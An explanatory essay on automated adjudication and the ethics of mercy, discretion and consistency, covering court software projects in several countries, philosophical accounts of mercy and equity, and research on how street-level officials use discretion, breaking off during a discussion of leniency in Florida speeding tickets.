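# Mercy, discretion and consistency in automated adjudication

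## What do mercy, discretion and consistency mean, and which systems already decide cases?

Adjudication means deciding a person's case under general rules. Courts, benefit offices, tax authorities and private arbitrators all do it. Automated adjudication uses software to make or draft the decision. The software may be a program that checks a date against a deadline, or a large language model (LLM), which responds to written prompts with text and can therefore work with documents and arguments. Both revive an old dispute over whether a decision-maker should make exceptions for individuals or hold everyone to the same terms.

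### A claim three days late

In an invented case, a woman loses her job and has 30 days to claim a benefit. On day 26 an ambulance takes her to hospital, where she stays for a week. She files on day 33, three days late, and attaches the hospital's discharge letter. She meets every other condition.

An official who applies the 30-day deadline strictly will refuse a claim made on day 33, whatever else is in the file. Such a deadline is a *rule* in the technical sense, because it fixes the outcome from facts that the legislature named in advance. The legislature could instead have written a *standard*, such as a requirement to claim "within a reasonable time", and left the weighing to whoever reads the file. Some deadlines combine the two, with 30 days as the norm and an extension for "good cause". Rules are easy to apply and their results are easy to predict, but they go wrong in cases that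 nobody foresaw. A standard can handle those cases, but two conscientious officials may disagree about what is reasonable.

Another official asks what the deadline is for. Suppose the legislature wanted the agency to check claims while employers' records were fresh, and wanted to stop people from putting off claims for months. A three-day delay does not harm the records, and the claimant was late because of a hospital stay. Refusing the claim would serve neither aim, so the official accepts it. This is *equity*: correcting a rule in a case where applying it literally would defeat its purpose or cause injustice. The classic account is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Lawmakers have to write in general terms that will not fit every case, so the equitable judge decides as the lawmaker would have done had he known of the case. An official who accepts the claim on this ground has the same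 reason to accept the next one from a hospital patient, whoever the claimant is.

Now change the facts a little. The form takes ten minutes, the claimant had her phone with her on the ward, and she put the matter off there just as she had for the 25 days before. The purpose of the deadline does reach her this time, and the official could refuse without any injustice. He accepts anyway, because she is ill and will lose her flat without the money. *Mercy* is leniency out of concern for the person, where the law allowed the harsher outcome or the person deserved it. Someone who argues from equity denies that refusal is the right result. Someone who shows mercy can grant that it is right, or at least allowable, and still hold back from it. (Whether it is fair to hold back for one person and not for another is a dispute of its own.)

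Finally, an official might accept the claim because the woman was polite on the telephone, because she went to school with his sister, or because it is Friday afternoon. She gets the same money, but this is an arbitrary favour because the official has no reason that he could state openly and apply to the next claimant.

Three of these four officials pay, and nobody could distinguish the three using payment records alone. All three decisions are examples of *leniency*, meaning any outcome lighter than the rule's ordinary result, whatever the reason for it. Researchers can count leniency, but a finding that a court or a program is lenient in one case out of five does not show that anyone was merciful. To tell mercy from equity or favouritism, researchers need evidence about reasons, which has to come from what officials wrote down or from experiments that change one fact in a file and record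 whether the decision changes.

*Discretion* is the freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules permit. If the statute reads "the agency shall refuse a claim made after 30 days", the official has no discretion, and paying a late claim out of pity breaks the law. If it reads "the agency may accept a late claim", she can lawfully accept or refuse. A statute that requires an extension for "good cause" falls between the two. In law the official must extend the deadline once she finds good cause, but the statute does not list the causes, so in practice she decides the borderline ones. Lawful mercy needs discretion, though an official can use the same discretion to be harsh. It is less clear whether equity needs it, since some judges will read an unwritten exception into a "shall" and others regard that as rewriting the statute.

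### Which cases are alike?

One argument against exceptions is the maxim that decision-makers should treat like cases alike. Almost nobody rejects it, partly because it commits them to so little. Suppose three more claims reach the agency after the deadline. One man is three days late because he was on holiday. A mother is three days late because her child was in hospital. Another man is nineteen days late because he had a long hospital stay. Decision-makers can't tell from the maxim alone which of them is like the first claimant.

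If only the deadline counts, all the cases are alike, and the agency treats them alike by refusing every one. If the length of the delay counts, the holidaymaker belongs with her and the long-stay patient does not. If ability to file counts, the patient belongs with her, the holidaymaker does not, and the mother's case is arguable. An agency that paid only people born in even-numbered years would also be treating like cases alike, by an absurd measure. H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that "treat like cases alike" is an empty form until someone settles which resemblances and differences are relevant. The answer has to come from the statute, its purpose or a moral argument.

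Exceptions don't always conflict with consistency. If the agency announces an exception for hospital patients and gives it to all of them, the exception is a more detailed rule. Conflict arises when the reason for sparing someone is hard to turn into a category, as is often true of mercy, or when officials apply the category unevenly.

Once someone has fixed a criterion that settles a case, inconsistency shows an error, because two officials who reach opposite results on identical files cannot both be following the criterion. Unwanted variation among decisions on the same or equivalent cases is called *noise*. It is a different fault from injustice. A program that refuses every hospital patient has no noise, but it treats fewer of them justly than a noisy office where half the staff pay such patients and half refuse them.

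### How software turns a file into a decision

The oldest way to automate decisions is to write the rules as code. A programmer turns the statute into instructions such as "if the claim was received more than 30 days after the job loss, refuse it." The claimant or a clerk fills in the fields, and the program checks the conditions and issues a letter. The *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026*, by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts, compares checking such a system to running a finger along a decision tree. A person can, at least in theory, retrace every step. The drawback the paper identifies is the labour of programming both the rules and the data by hand. German courts already use rule-based programs to compute deadlines, maintenance payments and legal aid.

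Identical entries always give the same result. Human choice now lies with the programmer, who decided that "receipt" means the upload and not the postmark, and with the clerk, who types in the date. The discharge letter changes nothing unless somebody built a field for it. A programmer also cannot write out in advance everything that a standard leaves open. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) recall that the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated in 1977 about computers replacing judges and ending judicial discretion, assuming that the law had become completely determinable. They reply that it has not and probably will not, because legal language is open-textured, meaning that its words have no fixed boundaries for cases their drafters did not think of, and because judges still disagree about how to read statutes.

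Statistical scoring starts from past cases with known outcomes. Developers choose features of these cases that they can express as numbers, then fit a weight to each feature so that the weighted sum predicts the outcome. In one common form, the sum is s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the x's are facts about the claimant (days late, previous late claims) and the w's are the weights. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a reviewing officer would find good cause for the delay. The agency chooses a threshold and accepts every claim whose probability is above it. According to Chen and colleagues, algorithms in some American states' criminal courts recommend sentences but do not determine them.

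An ordinary scoring model, once trained, returns the same score for the same inputs every time, so the German court presidents are too broad when they class everything that rests on machine learning as non-deterministic. Outcomes can still change when people change the system. If the agency lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6, it will accept every claim that scored between the two, which it would have refused before. If the developers refit the weights on newer cases, the woman's score changes although nothing about her has. And if the old files used for training come from an office that turned hospital patients away, the scores will be consistently harsh towards everyone like them.

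With an LLM, the operator writes a prompt that contains the statute, some instructions and the text of the file, discharge letter included. The model then builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number zᵢ for every candidate token i and converts these numbers into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The software draws the next token from this distribution. When T, the "temperature", is near zero, it almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks the others more often. One early draw, such as "however" instead of "therefore", can change the rest of the answer, so two runs on the same file may end in different decisions. This does not happen with coded rules or a finished score. Operators can lower the temperature, but the result may still depend on the wording of the prompt, the order of the documents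 and the version of the model.

A model can consider a discharge letter without a dedicated field for it. Anything else in the file can also affect its answer, including things that shouldn't count, such as the claimant's spelling. How much these details affect a model's decisions has to be tested. In Eric Posner's experiments, which the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises, models followed the legal rule where sympathy swayed human judges.

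### What is in use, and who signs

As of autumn 2026, a human signs the final decision in most of the court and arbitration projects that attract attention. The projects differ in whether the person or the software picks the result first.

Estonia comes closest to deciding cases without a person. Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes a semi-automated procedure for money claims of up to €8,000, which creditors file through a national online system. Software automatically generates and issues the payment order from information the parties supply, and creditors can enforce it like a judgment. Staff in one department of the Pärnu County Court determine jurisdiction and make sure the debtor receives the documents. The Estonian justice ministry's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) explains that automatically generated documents need no signature and that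 the department handled around half of the country's civil cases at that time. The ministry was responding to a widespread story, repeated by Chen and colleagues, that Estonia was building a robot judge for small claims. It called the story misleading and denied that any such project had existed.

Estonia's expedited payment order procedure is much closer to coded rules than to a judge, and it works because there is normally nothing to weigh. A creditor can use it only if the debtor raises no substantial objection. But ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that judges came to think it unsuitable for consumer credit, after many of these cases revealed lenders who had not followed the principles of responsible lending. "Responsible" is a standard, and applying it takes evidence that the procedure does not collect. *Učinkovitost algoritama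 u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, objects that somebody has to judge a case to be simple before a machine can decide it, and that this judgment may be wrong. The Estonian cases support that objection.

At the Frankfurt local court, the judge decides the outcome before the "Frauke" software drafts any text. The court receives about 15,000 claims a year from air passengers, and the tool helps judges write the judgments. According to Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg's *Hessen und Brandenburg kooperieren beim KI-Projekt „FraUKe“* (2023), the judge selects the type of case (bad weather, for example) and chooses whether to allow or dismiss the claim. The software then pulls the flight details from the pleadings and proposes text blocks for the facts and the reasons, all of which the judge can edit. Any leniency or severity therefore enters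 before the drafting starts. The Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte list Frauke as a completed project that produced a demonstrator, though it is often described as a running trial. In the same list, an assistant called OLGA is in live use for mass litigation over diesel cars in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, and the Erding local court is piloting a tool that drafts judgments in selected air-passenger cases. None of these tools may replace the judge, because the German constitution reserves adjudication to judges. The federal government (Bundesregierung) concludes in *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026) that a human must always make the final decision and answer for it.

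The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, has an "AI arbitrator" that proposes the result of a case. It opened in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who agree to use it and argue their case on documents alone, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The parties first check the system's account of what they submitted. The system then drafts an award, and a human arbitrator revises it if necessary and issues it. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) adds that the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. The association's own fact sheet (2025) calls the draft a recommended award and claims savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time. These figures do not cover how often the arbitrator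 changes the draft, which readers would need to know to judge how much the human review matters.

Taiwan's tool also gives the judge a complete draft ruling. In *Courts to trial AI to draft rulings*, Wu and Chung reported in August 2023 that the Judicial Yuan, which runs the island's courts, had developed the tool with Chunghwa Telecom, using rulings from 1996 to 2021, and was close to a trial run. Bug describes tests in drink-driving and fraud cases, in which the software supplies the facts, legal reasoning, citations and conclusion for the judge to review and amend. These press accounts show that the tool was tested, but not that it is in routine use.

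American courts have begun similar pilot projects. The legal blog Abusive Discretion (2026), citing the news site CalMatters, reports that the superior courts of Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing a tool from the company Learned Hand, which uses commercial LLMs to write research memos and draft orders for judges. The courts use it mainly in civil cases for now. The Los Angeles contract, worth about $314,000, includes a plan to assess the tool for criminal, family and probate work.

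## Is it unfair to spare one person and not another?

In the invented case, an official paid a late claim out of mercy. The claimant had no good excuse, but she was ill and would have lost her flat. Suppose the official then refuses the next claimant, who is just as late, just as ill and just as close to eviction, and has no better excuse. The statute permits the refusal, but he can complain that the official spared her and not him.

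Philosophers have mostly discussed this complaint in connection with punishment. Most of their arguments also apply to benefits and penalties, but some depend on features of criminal law that a benefit office lacks.

### The dilemma

Suppose a crime normally carries ten years in prison, and a judge is inclined to give six. Either a fact about the offender or crime makes six years the right sentence, or there is no such fact.

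If something about the offender's case justifies six years instead of ten, such as a gang's threats against his family, then justice requires six. A judge who insisted on ten would be making a mistake, and every other offender in that position could also demand six. The shorter sentence is not mercy, because the court owes it to him.

If nothing about an offender's case makes him deserve less than ten years, a judge who gives him six departs from justice. That would be objectionable even if he were the only offender in the world. It also gives a grievance to another man who did the same thing, got ten years and can't find out why. As Bell (2008) puts it in *Uncompromising Mercy*, mercy either undermines justice or collapses into it.

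In the eleventh century, Anselm asked in *Proslogium* how a perfectly just God can give eternal life to people who deserve eternal death. He reasoned that whatever is not done justly ought not to be done, so if God pitied the wicked unjustly, he ought not to pity them. Anselm thought it impious to believe that, and concluded that God pities them justly. This pity is just because it fits God's goodness, not because sinners deserve it, and someone who is good to both the wicked and the righteous is better than someone who is good only to the righteous. But Anselm admitted that this explains only why God spares anyone. Among people who are "alike wicked", God saves some and condemns others, and Anselm thought that we cannot understand why. A believer may be able to accept that, but a court could hardly tell a defendant that no one can understand why it spared someone equally guilty and not him.

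Murphy gave the dilemma a secular form in *Mercy and Legal Justice* (1986) and returned to it in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton. In the later book, he argued that if mercy tempers justice, a merciful act may be unjust. Since injustice is a vice, mercy would be a vice too, "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality".

Murphy addresses this problem by asking whose claim the merciful person gives up. A creditor who lets a poor debtor off wrongs nobody, because she had a right to collect the money but no duty to do so. A criminal judge, however, has a duty to impose just sentences. Murphy warns that a judge who is moved by the offender in front of her may lose sight of a system that protects everyone else. He thinks she should still fit the sentence to the individual, but as a matter of justice rather than mercy. On this view, the benefit official is more like the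 judge than the creditor, since the money he gives away is not his own.

Perry, in *Mercy*, doubts that the word is so narrow. A pirate who spares a captive shows mercy, although he never had any right to kill him. Perry's main example is Sharanda Jones, whom a Texas court convicted in 1999 of conspiring to distribute cocaine. She got life without parole for a first, non-violent offence. In 2015 President Obama cut the sentence to the 16 years she had served, because the punishment did not fit the crime. By Murphy's definition this was justice, not mercy, though it counts as mercy under American law and Jones's own lawyer called it that. For fairness, the label matters less than the fact that Obama also released many other people to whom his reason applied, who were serving excessive sentences for non-violent drug offences.

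### Correcting the rule

Aristotle's account of equity fits the Jones case. In book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he treats equity as a kind of justice that is better than the letter of the law. He compares it to the lead measuring strip that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. The comparison also helps with the worry about consistency, because the strip bends in the same way around two identical stones.

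Defending leniency as equity therefore means accepting the first half of the dilemma. The leniency is owed, not given as a favour, so the official has to extend it to everyone in the same position. Much of what governments have called mercy was of this kind. Tasioulas (2003) writes in *Mercy* that the English crown used its prerogative of mercy for centuries to separate accidental from intentional killings, because the law of murder did not distinguish between them.

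If officials may correct a rule that is too harsh for a case, why not one that is too lenient? Suppose a claimant knows that his former employer will destroy the records on day 28, so he waits until day 29 to file. He has met the deadline but defeated its purpose, and an official who reasoned only from purpose would refuse him. Tasioulas answers that people are entitled to rely on the penalties that the law announced in advance, and that increasing a penalty betrays that reliance in a way that reducing it doesn't. He is writing about crime, but the claimant could make much the same argument about a published deadline.

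Equity doesn't justify helping the claimant who simply put off the form. The deadline was meant for people like her, so there is no error to correct. Helping her would need a different justification.

### Looking at how a person came to act

The Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote *On Mercy* for the young emperor Nero, thought mercy goes beyond equity. In a passage that Merlin CCC (2023) reproduces, he tells the ruler to search out the truth and protect the innocent, but says this all belongs to justice. Mercy is imposing less punishment than one deservedly could. Seneca recommended it to Nero partly because it suits emperors, and its association with them has hurt its reputation ever since. Kant called clemency the most slippery of a sovereign's rights, because it lets the sovereign display his majesty by doing injustice.

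In *Equity and Mercy*, Nussbaum (1993) draws on Seneca for an approach to mercy better suited to a democracy. She wants a judge to follow an offender's life as a reader follows a character in a novel, with attention to the circumstances that made it hard to act well. The judge can still find that the offender did wrong and was responsible for it. But Nussbaum expects that learning how he came to do it will soften a sentence much more often than harden it, because so many obstacles stand in the way of a decent life.

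On this account, mercy responds to facts that a judge can name and look for in the next file, such as violence in childhood or extreme poverty. However, if such a history makes an offender less blameworthy, he deserves less punishment, and the leniency is justice rather than mercy. Nussbaum needs the history to count in his favour without cancelling his fault. Her account also focuses on the offender's life before the crime, so, as Tasioulas points out, it barely covers an offender who has since become terminally ill.

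The method also creates a practical fairness problem. How much a judge learns about a person's life depends on how much time she has, what she asks and how well the person can tell his story. Two people with equally hard lives may receive different decisions because one has a good lawyer or writes a better letter. Officials can give only limited attention of this kind, and nobody has shown that they would distribute it evenly.

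### Mercy as a reason that competes with desert

Tasioulas attacks the dilemma at its assumption that desert settles what a judge should do. He thinks that punishment exists to communicate society's condemnation of a wrong. Desert fixes how much condemnation the wrong calls for. A judge may still have reasons of compassion to impose less than that, and Tasioulas draws four kinds from legal practice:

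- The offender's upbringing put severe obstacles in the way of forming a decent character.
- He is generally law-abiding, but committed the crime under pressures that most people never face.
- He is already suffering so badly that the full punishment would be cruel.
- He has sincerely repented and changed his life.

One of his examples is a father who broke the law by failing to fit smoke detectors and then lost his whole family in a fire. His loss does not make him less guilty, but he is already consumed by what he did, and a full sentence would make him attend to his wrongdoing as though he were not already doing so.

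The hardest part is showing that these reasons are separate from desert. Tasioulas imagines a woman who kills her sleeping partner after years of terrible abuse and has no legal defence. The judge first considers what she deserves. The abuse makes her less culpable than someone who kills for money, but she still deserves a substantial sentence because she killed intentionally. The judge then asks whether even this reduced sentence would be too harsh for a basically decent person who should never have been in that position. Tasioulas argues that if we think she should go almost unpunished, lower culpability can't be the whole explanation. This is persuasive for readers who share the intuition, but a strict retributivist could reply that she deserves the sentence and ought to serve it.

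Tasioulas can use the argument to answer Murphy's paradox. He holds that a just sentence can also be cruel, and that when the cruelty is bad enough, the judge has a duty to show mercy. But he doesn't think the offender has a right to it. Judges can't be certain that repentance is genuine, for instance, and they take a risk on behalf of the community when they believe it. He suggests that offenders instead have a right to present a case for mercy. Duff, in *The Intrusion of Mercy*, uses the same theory of punishment but thinks that a merciful sentencer steps outside her legal role. He accepts that she should sometimes do so, though rarely in a decent legal system.

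If judges have a duty to be merciful whenever the grounds are strong enough, most of the problem of unequal treatment disappears, because they have the same duty to other offenders with equally strong grounds. The problem remains where desert and compassion are so evenly matched that a judge could reasonably go either way. Tasioulas observes that the unlucky offender in such a case gets only what he would have got in a system without mercy, but he still objects that the length of a prison sentence would depend on the judge's personality. He proposes legal rules for these close cases, though he thinks the rules might require a judge to act against her own moral character.

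The observation about the unlucky offender is weaker still in a benefit office with a fixed budget. Every undeserving claim that an official pays there leaves less money for other people, so the claimants he refuses may end up worse off than if he had never shown mercy at all. (Whether a machine could have the compassion that Tasioulas's definition requires is a separate matter.)

### Equal treatment

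Dan Markel, an American criminal law scholar, thought that the state should not show mercy at all. According to Hessick's *Equality and Justice* (2025), Markel argued in *Against Mercy* (2004) that everyone in a liberal democracy is entitled to the same package of liberties under the law. If the state imprisons one offender and lets off another who did the same thing, he reasoned, they no longer have the same package. Markel accepted leniency based on the offender's choice to commit the crime or on how serious the crime was. He called this equitable discretion, and objected only to leniency for other reasons.

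Markel's appeal to equal treatment doesn't by itself rule out leniency for reasons unrelated to the seriousness of the offence. Suppose a legislature told judges to reduce the sentence of every parent whose negligence killed their child. All such parents would be treated alike, but the reason for the reduction would have nothing to do with how serious the offence was. To rule this out, Markel has to add that only facts about the crime are relevant. Hessick notes that he sometimes did add this, as a retributivist who held that punishment should follow from wrongdoing. But this doesn't follow from the maxim that we should treat like cases alike, because the maxim doesn't specify which similarities matter.

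Markel's position did not commit him to harshness either. In 2003 Governor George Ryan of Illinois commuted the sentence of every prisoner on the state's death row. Markel (2005) argued in *State, Be Not Proud* that retributive justice permitted the commutations and might even have required them.

In his last, unfinished manuscript, he went further and argued that the American constitution forbids sentencing systems that let judges choose within wide ranges with no real guidance, no duty to give reasons and no meaningful review. Hessick agrees that the lack of reasons and review is a problem, but she disagrees about the remedy. She thinks that rules written in advance make sentences more uniform but less proportionate to the crime, because drafters always leave out some relevant distinctions. She cites Stephen Breyer, a main drafter of the federal sentencing guidelines, who conceded that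 the number of possible distinctions is "endless". She also denies that discretion amounts to a lottery. A judge who tossed a coin would not be exercising discretion, and in countries where appeal courts review sentences, their rulings have gradually narrowed the differences between judges.

Hessick's argument is strong for sentencing, where the relevant facts seldom recur in the same combination. She accepts the usual view that standards are better when it is too hard to work out the right answer in advance. With a benefit deadline, it is often possible to do so, because thousands of people miss it, many of them for the same few reasons, and an agency could list the good reasons.

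### Following a rule that gives the wrong result

In *Retributivism, Deficits & Institutionalism*, Bowers (2025) compares Markel to Justice Keen, a character in a 1949 story by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In the story, trapped cave explorers kill and eat a companion to survive. Keen votes to uphold their murder convictions because the statute has no exception for them, whatever he thinks of the result. Bowers compares himself to Justice Foster, who would find an exception.

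Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) is the best-known philosophical defence of judges like Keen. Schauer's example is a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy the customers. Some dogs annoy nobody, and some children annoy customers more than dogs do, so the ban covers cases it shouldn't and misses others. If the owner lets in every well-behaved dog, he has stopped following the rule and is deciding each time whether the customers will be annoyed. On Schauer's account, a person follows a rule only if he sometimes obeys it even when its purpose would favour breaking it.

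Predictability is part of the answer. People can plan around a 30-day deadline, and they don't have to hire someone who knows whether a particular office accepts a hospital stay as an excuse for missing it.

Schauer also argues from modesty. An official who departs from a rule whenever it seems wrong will sometimes be mistaken, and rules guard against those mistakes. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 late claims have a good cause. A strict deadline refuses all 1,000, including the 50 good ones, so it makes 50 mistakes. Officials with discretion who judge claims correctly 90% of the time refuse 5 good claims and pay 95 bad ones, making 100 mistakes, twice as many as the deadline.

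The result depends on how many claims have a good cause. If 200 did, the strict deadline would produce 200 mistakes and the officials would still make 100. It also depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that refusing a sick person who had a good cause is ten times as bad as paying someone who didn't. In the original example, the deadline's mistakes then count as 500 (50 × 10) and the officials' as 145 (5 × 10 + 95), so discretion is much better. Modesty is a reason for strict rules where good exceptions are rare, officials are unreliable and a wrongful refusal does limited harm.

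A rule also divides power by settling who decides. When a legislature sets a limit of 30 days, it decides for itself how late is too late, and an official who reopens the question takes a decision that was not given to him. This matters even if he has better judgment than the legislature, as he may well have, because voters can remove legislators but most of them will never know who he is.

Schauer points out that a rule often treats *unlike* cases alike because it ignores differences that matter, as with the hospital patient and the holidaymaker who both file on day 33. He does not argue that treating like cases alike makes rules fairer. He thinks officials should treat a rule as a strong presumption and set it aside when the reasons against applying it are especially powerful.

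### Why agencies distrust mercy

Some of Schauer's caution is also found in modern government, for different reasons. Barkow (2008), in *The Ascent of the Administrative State and the Demise of Mercy*, connects the decline of mercy in American criminal law with the growth of administrative agencies. Lawyers who are used to agencies expect trained officials to make decisions and courts to check them for unfairness. A governor's pardon and a jury's acquittal of a defendant it believes to be guilty both conflict with that expectation, because neither decision requires training and no court can review it.

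Barkow nevertheless wants to keep these powers in criminal cases. In *Mercy's Decline and Administrative Law's Ascendance* (2009) she argues that criminal law differs too much from administrative law for the same framework to govern both. Osler (2026), in *American Mercy*, likewise urges Americans to repair the clemency process rather than gut the power over presidents' recent use of it.

Barkow's defence of unreviewable mercy doesn't extend to benefit claims and tax penalties, because agencies handle these routinely. An official who wants to depart from a rule in these cases has to expect someone to ask why.

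### The people who are not in the room

In a footnote to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785, 4:430), Kant explains why "do not do to others what you would not want done to yourself" can't be the basis of morality. One of his objections is that a criminal could use it against the judge who sentences him. The judge would not want to go to prison, so by that principle he should not send anyone else there.

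The criminal is right about what the judge would want in his place, but his argument fails because it asks the judge to change places with only one person. The judge also has duties to the victim, to people the offender might harm and to everyone who has served a sentence for the same crime. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the moral philosopher R. M. Hare defended the golden rule this way, arguing that a judge who uses it must put himself in the place of everyone his decision affects. The rule then no longer requires him to release the criminal, but it doesn't require him to be severe either, because the criminal still counts.

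Angelo, the strict deputy in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, makes a version of the argument. Futility Closet's *Strain'd* (2024) quotes his claim that he shows pity most when he shows justice, "For then I pity those I do not know". The argument is good, although Angelo is a bad judge. He has condemned a man to death for sleeping with his fiancée, and he soon offers to spare him if the man's sister will sleep with Angelo. Concern for absent people is easy to profess because they are not there to say what they want, and some of them might want the judge to be merciful.

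A benefit office has to consider many people besides the claimant in front of it. Some filed on time although it was difficult. Others were refused last year for the same three-day delay and did not appeal. The largest group, and the hardest to see, is probably the people who missed the deadline, read the statute and never applied. If an official makes exceptions only for those who ask, he favours people confident enough to ask.

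Kant's point doesn't rule out sparing the person in the room, but it does affect what the official must be able to say to the others. The positions are similar on this. Aristotle's judge makes the correction that the lawmaker would have made for anyone in that situation. Tasioulas's grounds for mercy can recur from case to case, and Markel wanted reasons that officials could articulate. Even Schauer's strong presumption can be overridden by reasons, though not by an official's mood. The exceptions are Anselm's God, who owes us no explanation, and the juries that Barkow defends, which may keep their reasons to themselves but can still have good ones.

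A difference in outcome needs a reason that the decision-maker could state openly and would apply to the next person. The official who paid the woman because she was ill and about to lose her flat had such a reason. It applied equally to the man who came after her, so refusing him was unfair unless the official can give a reason for treating him differently.

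## How do officials use their discretion?

Researchers have studied whether officials who make exceptions have reasons that they would apply to the next person. They have sat in welfare offices, recorded officials' stories about their work and analysed large sets of tickets and case records.

Much of this research builds on the work of the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he grouped together teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges because they all deal with people in person and have wide discretion over benefits or penalties. He argued that these workers make public policy themselves, because their individual decisions add up to what their agency does.

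### Why more rules don't remove discretion

Lipsky thought a thick rulebook could give officials more discretion. Welfare departments' regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could reliably follow only the most basic ones and had to choose when to invoke the rest. Police officers see more offences in a working day than they could make arrests for, so they have to overlook some. The law may not grant either group this discretion, but the people they deal with still depend on their choices.

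Lipsky doubted that better-written rules would help. Many situations are too complicated for written instructions, such as a police officer's encounter with someone who may turn violent. Other tasks require attention to the person. Uniform sentences might make criminal justice more equal, but people also want a judge to respond to what is unusual about an offender. Lipsky added a less flattering reason: discretion also survives because it is good for workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

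Some jobs involve much less discretion than others. An officer who processes gun permits has little, while prison guards at the time could report an inmate for "silent insolence", which might mean a dirty look.

Reformers have tried both to limit officials' discretion and to expand it, sometimes at the same time. Lipsky describes health planners who gave untrained ambulance dispatchers a fixed procedure for identifying emergencies, and others who wanted to replace untrained hospital admission clerks with professionals more sensitive to patients' problems. He expected reformers to keep moving between the two approaches, because the public wants its agencies to be both impartial and compassionate. He also wrote that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

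### How habits become policy

Street-level work is hard, Lipsky argues, because the job calls for a response to each person and the workload makes that impossible. A teacher with a large class cannot respond to each child, and a caseworker with a huge caseload cannot look into each family's situation. Lipsky contrasts them with a drill sergeant, who can get good results without knowing anything about the recruits as individuals.

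Officials take shortcuts, such as sorting people into types and dealing with each type in a standard way. They also ration their help, for example by making people queue. Lipsky observed that welfare administration tends to reduce the number of people who apply, even though most officials don't openly discourage anyone.

Suppose the benefit office in the invented case receives 80 late claims a week, and the clerks have time to read the attachments to only ten. They start opening only those with a hospital's letterhead. The statute still offers an extension to anyone with good cause, but in practice the exception now covers only hospital patients who sent a letter on that letterhead. The office refuses a claimant who was in intensive care because the clerks never open the handwritten note in which her landlord explained this. Nobody decided on this policy, and the agency's director may not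 know about it.

Managers care about results, costs and anything that might attract criticism, while workers need to get through the pile of cases safely. Workers therefore develop methods that agency policy forbids but that the agency may depend on. Lipsky's most disturbing example is police brutality, which violates policy but which supervisors may partly overlook to persuade officers to risk assault. The public's goals conflict too. Some people want welfare offices to check applications less, to save money and spare recipients harassment, while others want more checks to catch abuse.

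Clients have to guess how to behave in these conditions. If they wait patiently, they may get no attention, but if they demand their rights, they may annoy the worker who decides their case. Lipsky thought workers at their best find ways to handle large numbers of people fairly, and at their worst give in to favouritism and stereotypes. His book presents a theory based on observation, so it can explain why both happen but can't show how often.

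### Judging who is worthy

*Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (Maynard-Moody and Musheno, 2003) studied discretion by asking officials for stories. The archived data from the project, *Justice in the Delivery of Government Services*, cover a total of 48 police officers, middle-school teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors (who help disabled people find work) at five sites in two American states between 1996 and 1999. Each participant prepared two or three stories about times when a sense of fairness or unfairness had affected a decision. The researchers recorded the stories, interrupted as little as possible and asked for missing details at the end.

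In these stories, officials usually explained their decisions by the kind of person they thought they were dealing with, and less often by what the law required. They bent rules or did extra work for people they judged worthy, and applied the rules strictly or did the minimum for people they judged unworthy. Strict enforcement is therefore less neutral than it looks. In an office that often makes exceptions, an official who applies the rules strictly to a claimant may have decided not to help them.

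The researchers did not choose the 48 participants at random, and they asked specifically for cases in which fairness mattered, so the stories leave out much routine work. People also tend to tell stories that justify what they did. The stories are good evidence of what officials regard as an acceptable reason, but we can't use them to estimate what share of decisions depends on worthiness.

How officials use their discretion depends heavily on what makes someone seem worthy to them. *Identity- versus effort-based bureaucratic discrimination among mobile European Union citizens* distinguishes deservingness that people earn through effort, such as looking for a job before asking for welfare, from deservingness that officials attach to an identity. Effort is relevant if a programme requires people to look for work, but much less relevant to who should get a shelter bed on a cold night.

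Officials may also mistake good manners for effort or need. *Equity in access through a digital hospital appointment system* describes registration staff in Türkiye who helped some patients as a matter of conscience but could not do so for everyone. One said, "We can't call physicians for every patient". The researchers warn that such help may go to patients who seem cooperative, grateful or articulate, while others with greater needs get less. They base this warning largely on earlier studies and found only slight evidence of this pattern in their own interviews.

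The official's temperament matters as well, so two officials might treat the same claimant differently. *When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017) describes three ways in which street-level workers can go wrong: they can become indifferent, enforcers preoccupied with catching abuse, or caregivers too absorbed in helping the person in front of them. Zacka did eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States and found the work less governed by rules than outsiders suppose.

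### Who gets a discount on a speeding ticket?

Speeding tickets provide better data because leniency shows up in the records. In Florida, the fine jumps when the charged speed reaches 10 mph over the limit. An officer who stops someone at 15 mph over can write down 9 and save the driver a lot of money. According to Conversable Economist's *Leniency in Speeding Tickets* (2017), an early version of the main study used roughly 1 million tickets that about 1,300 Florida Highway Patrol officers wrote between 2005 and 2015.

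More than 30% of all tickets were for 9 mph over the limit, according to Quartz's *New research shows racial bias is often about who the police go*. If officers always recorded the true speed, the number of tickets should change gradually from one speed to the next, without a spike at 9 mph. Some of those drivers really were going 9 mph over, but there is no reason so many would choose exactly that speed. Economists call this clustering just below a threshold "bunching", and its size indicates how lenient officers are.

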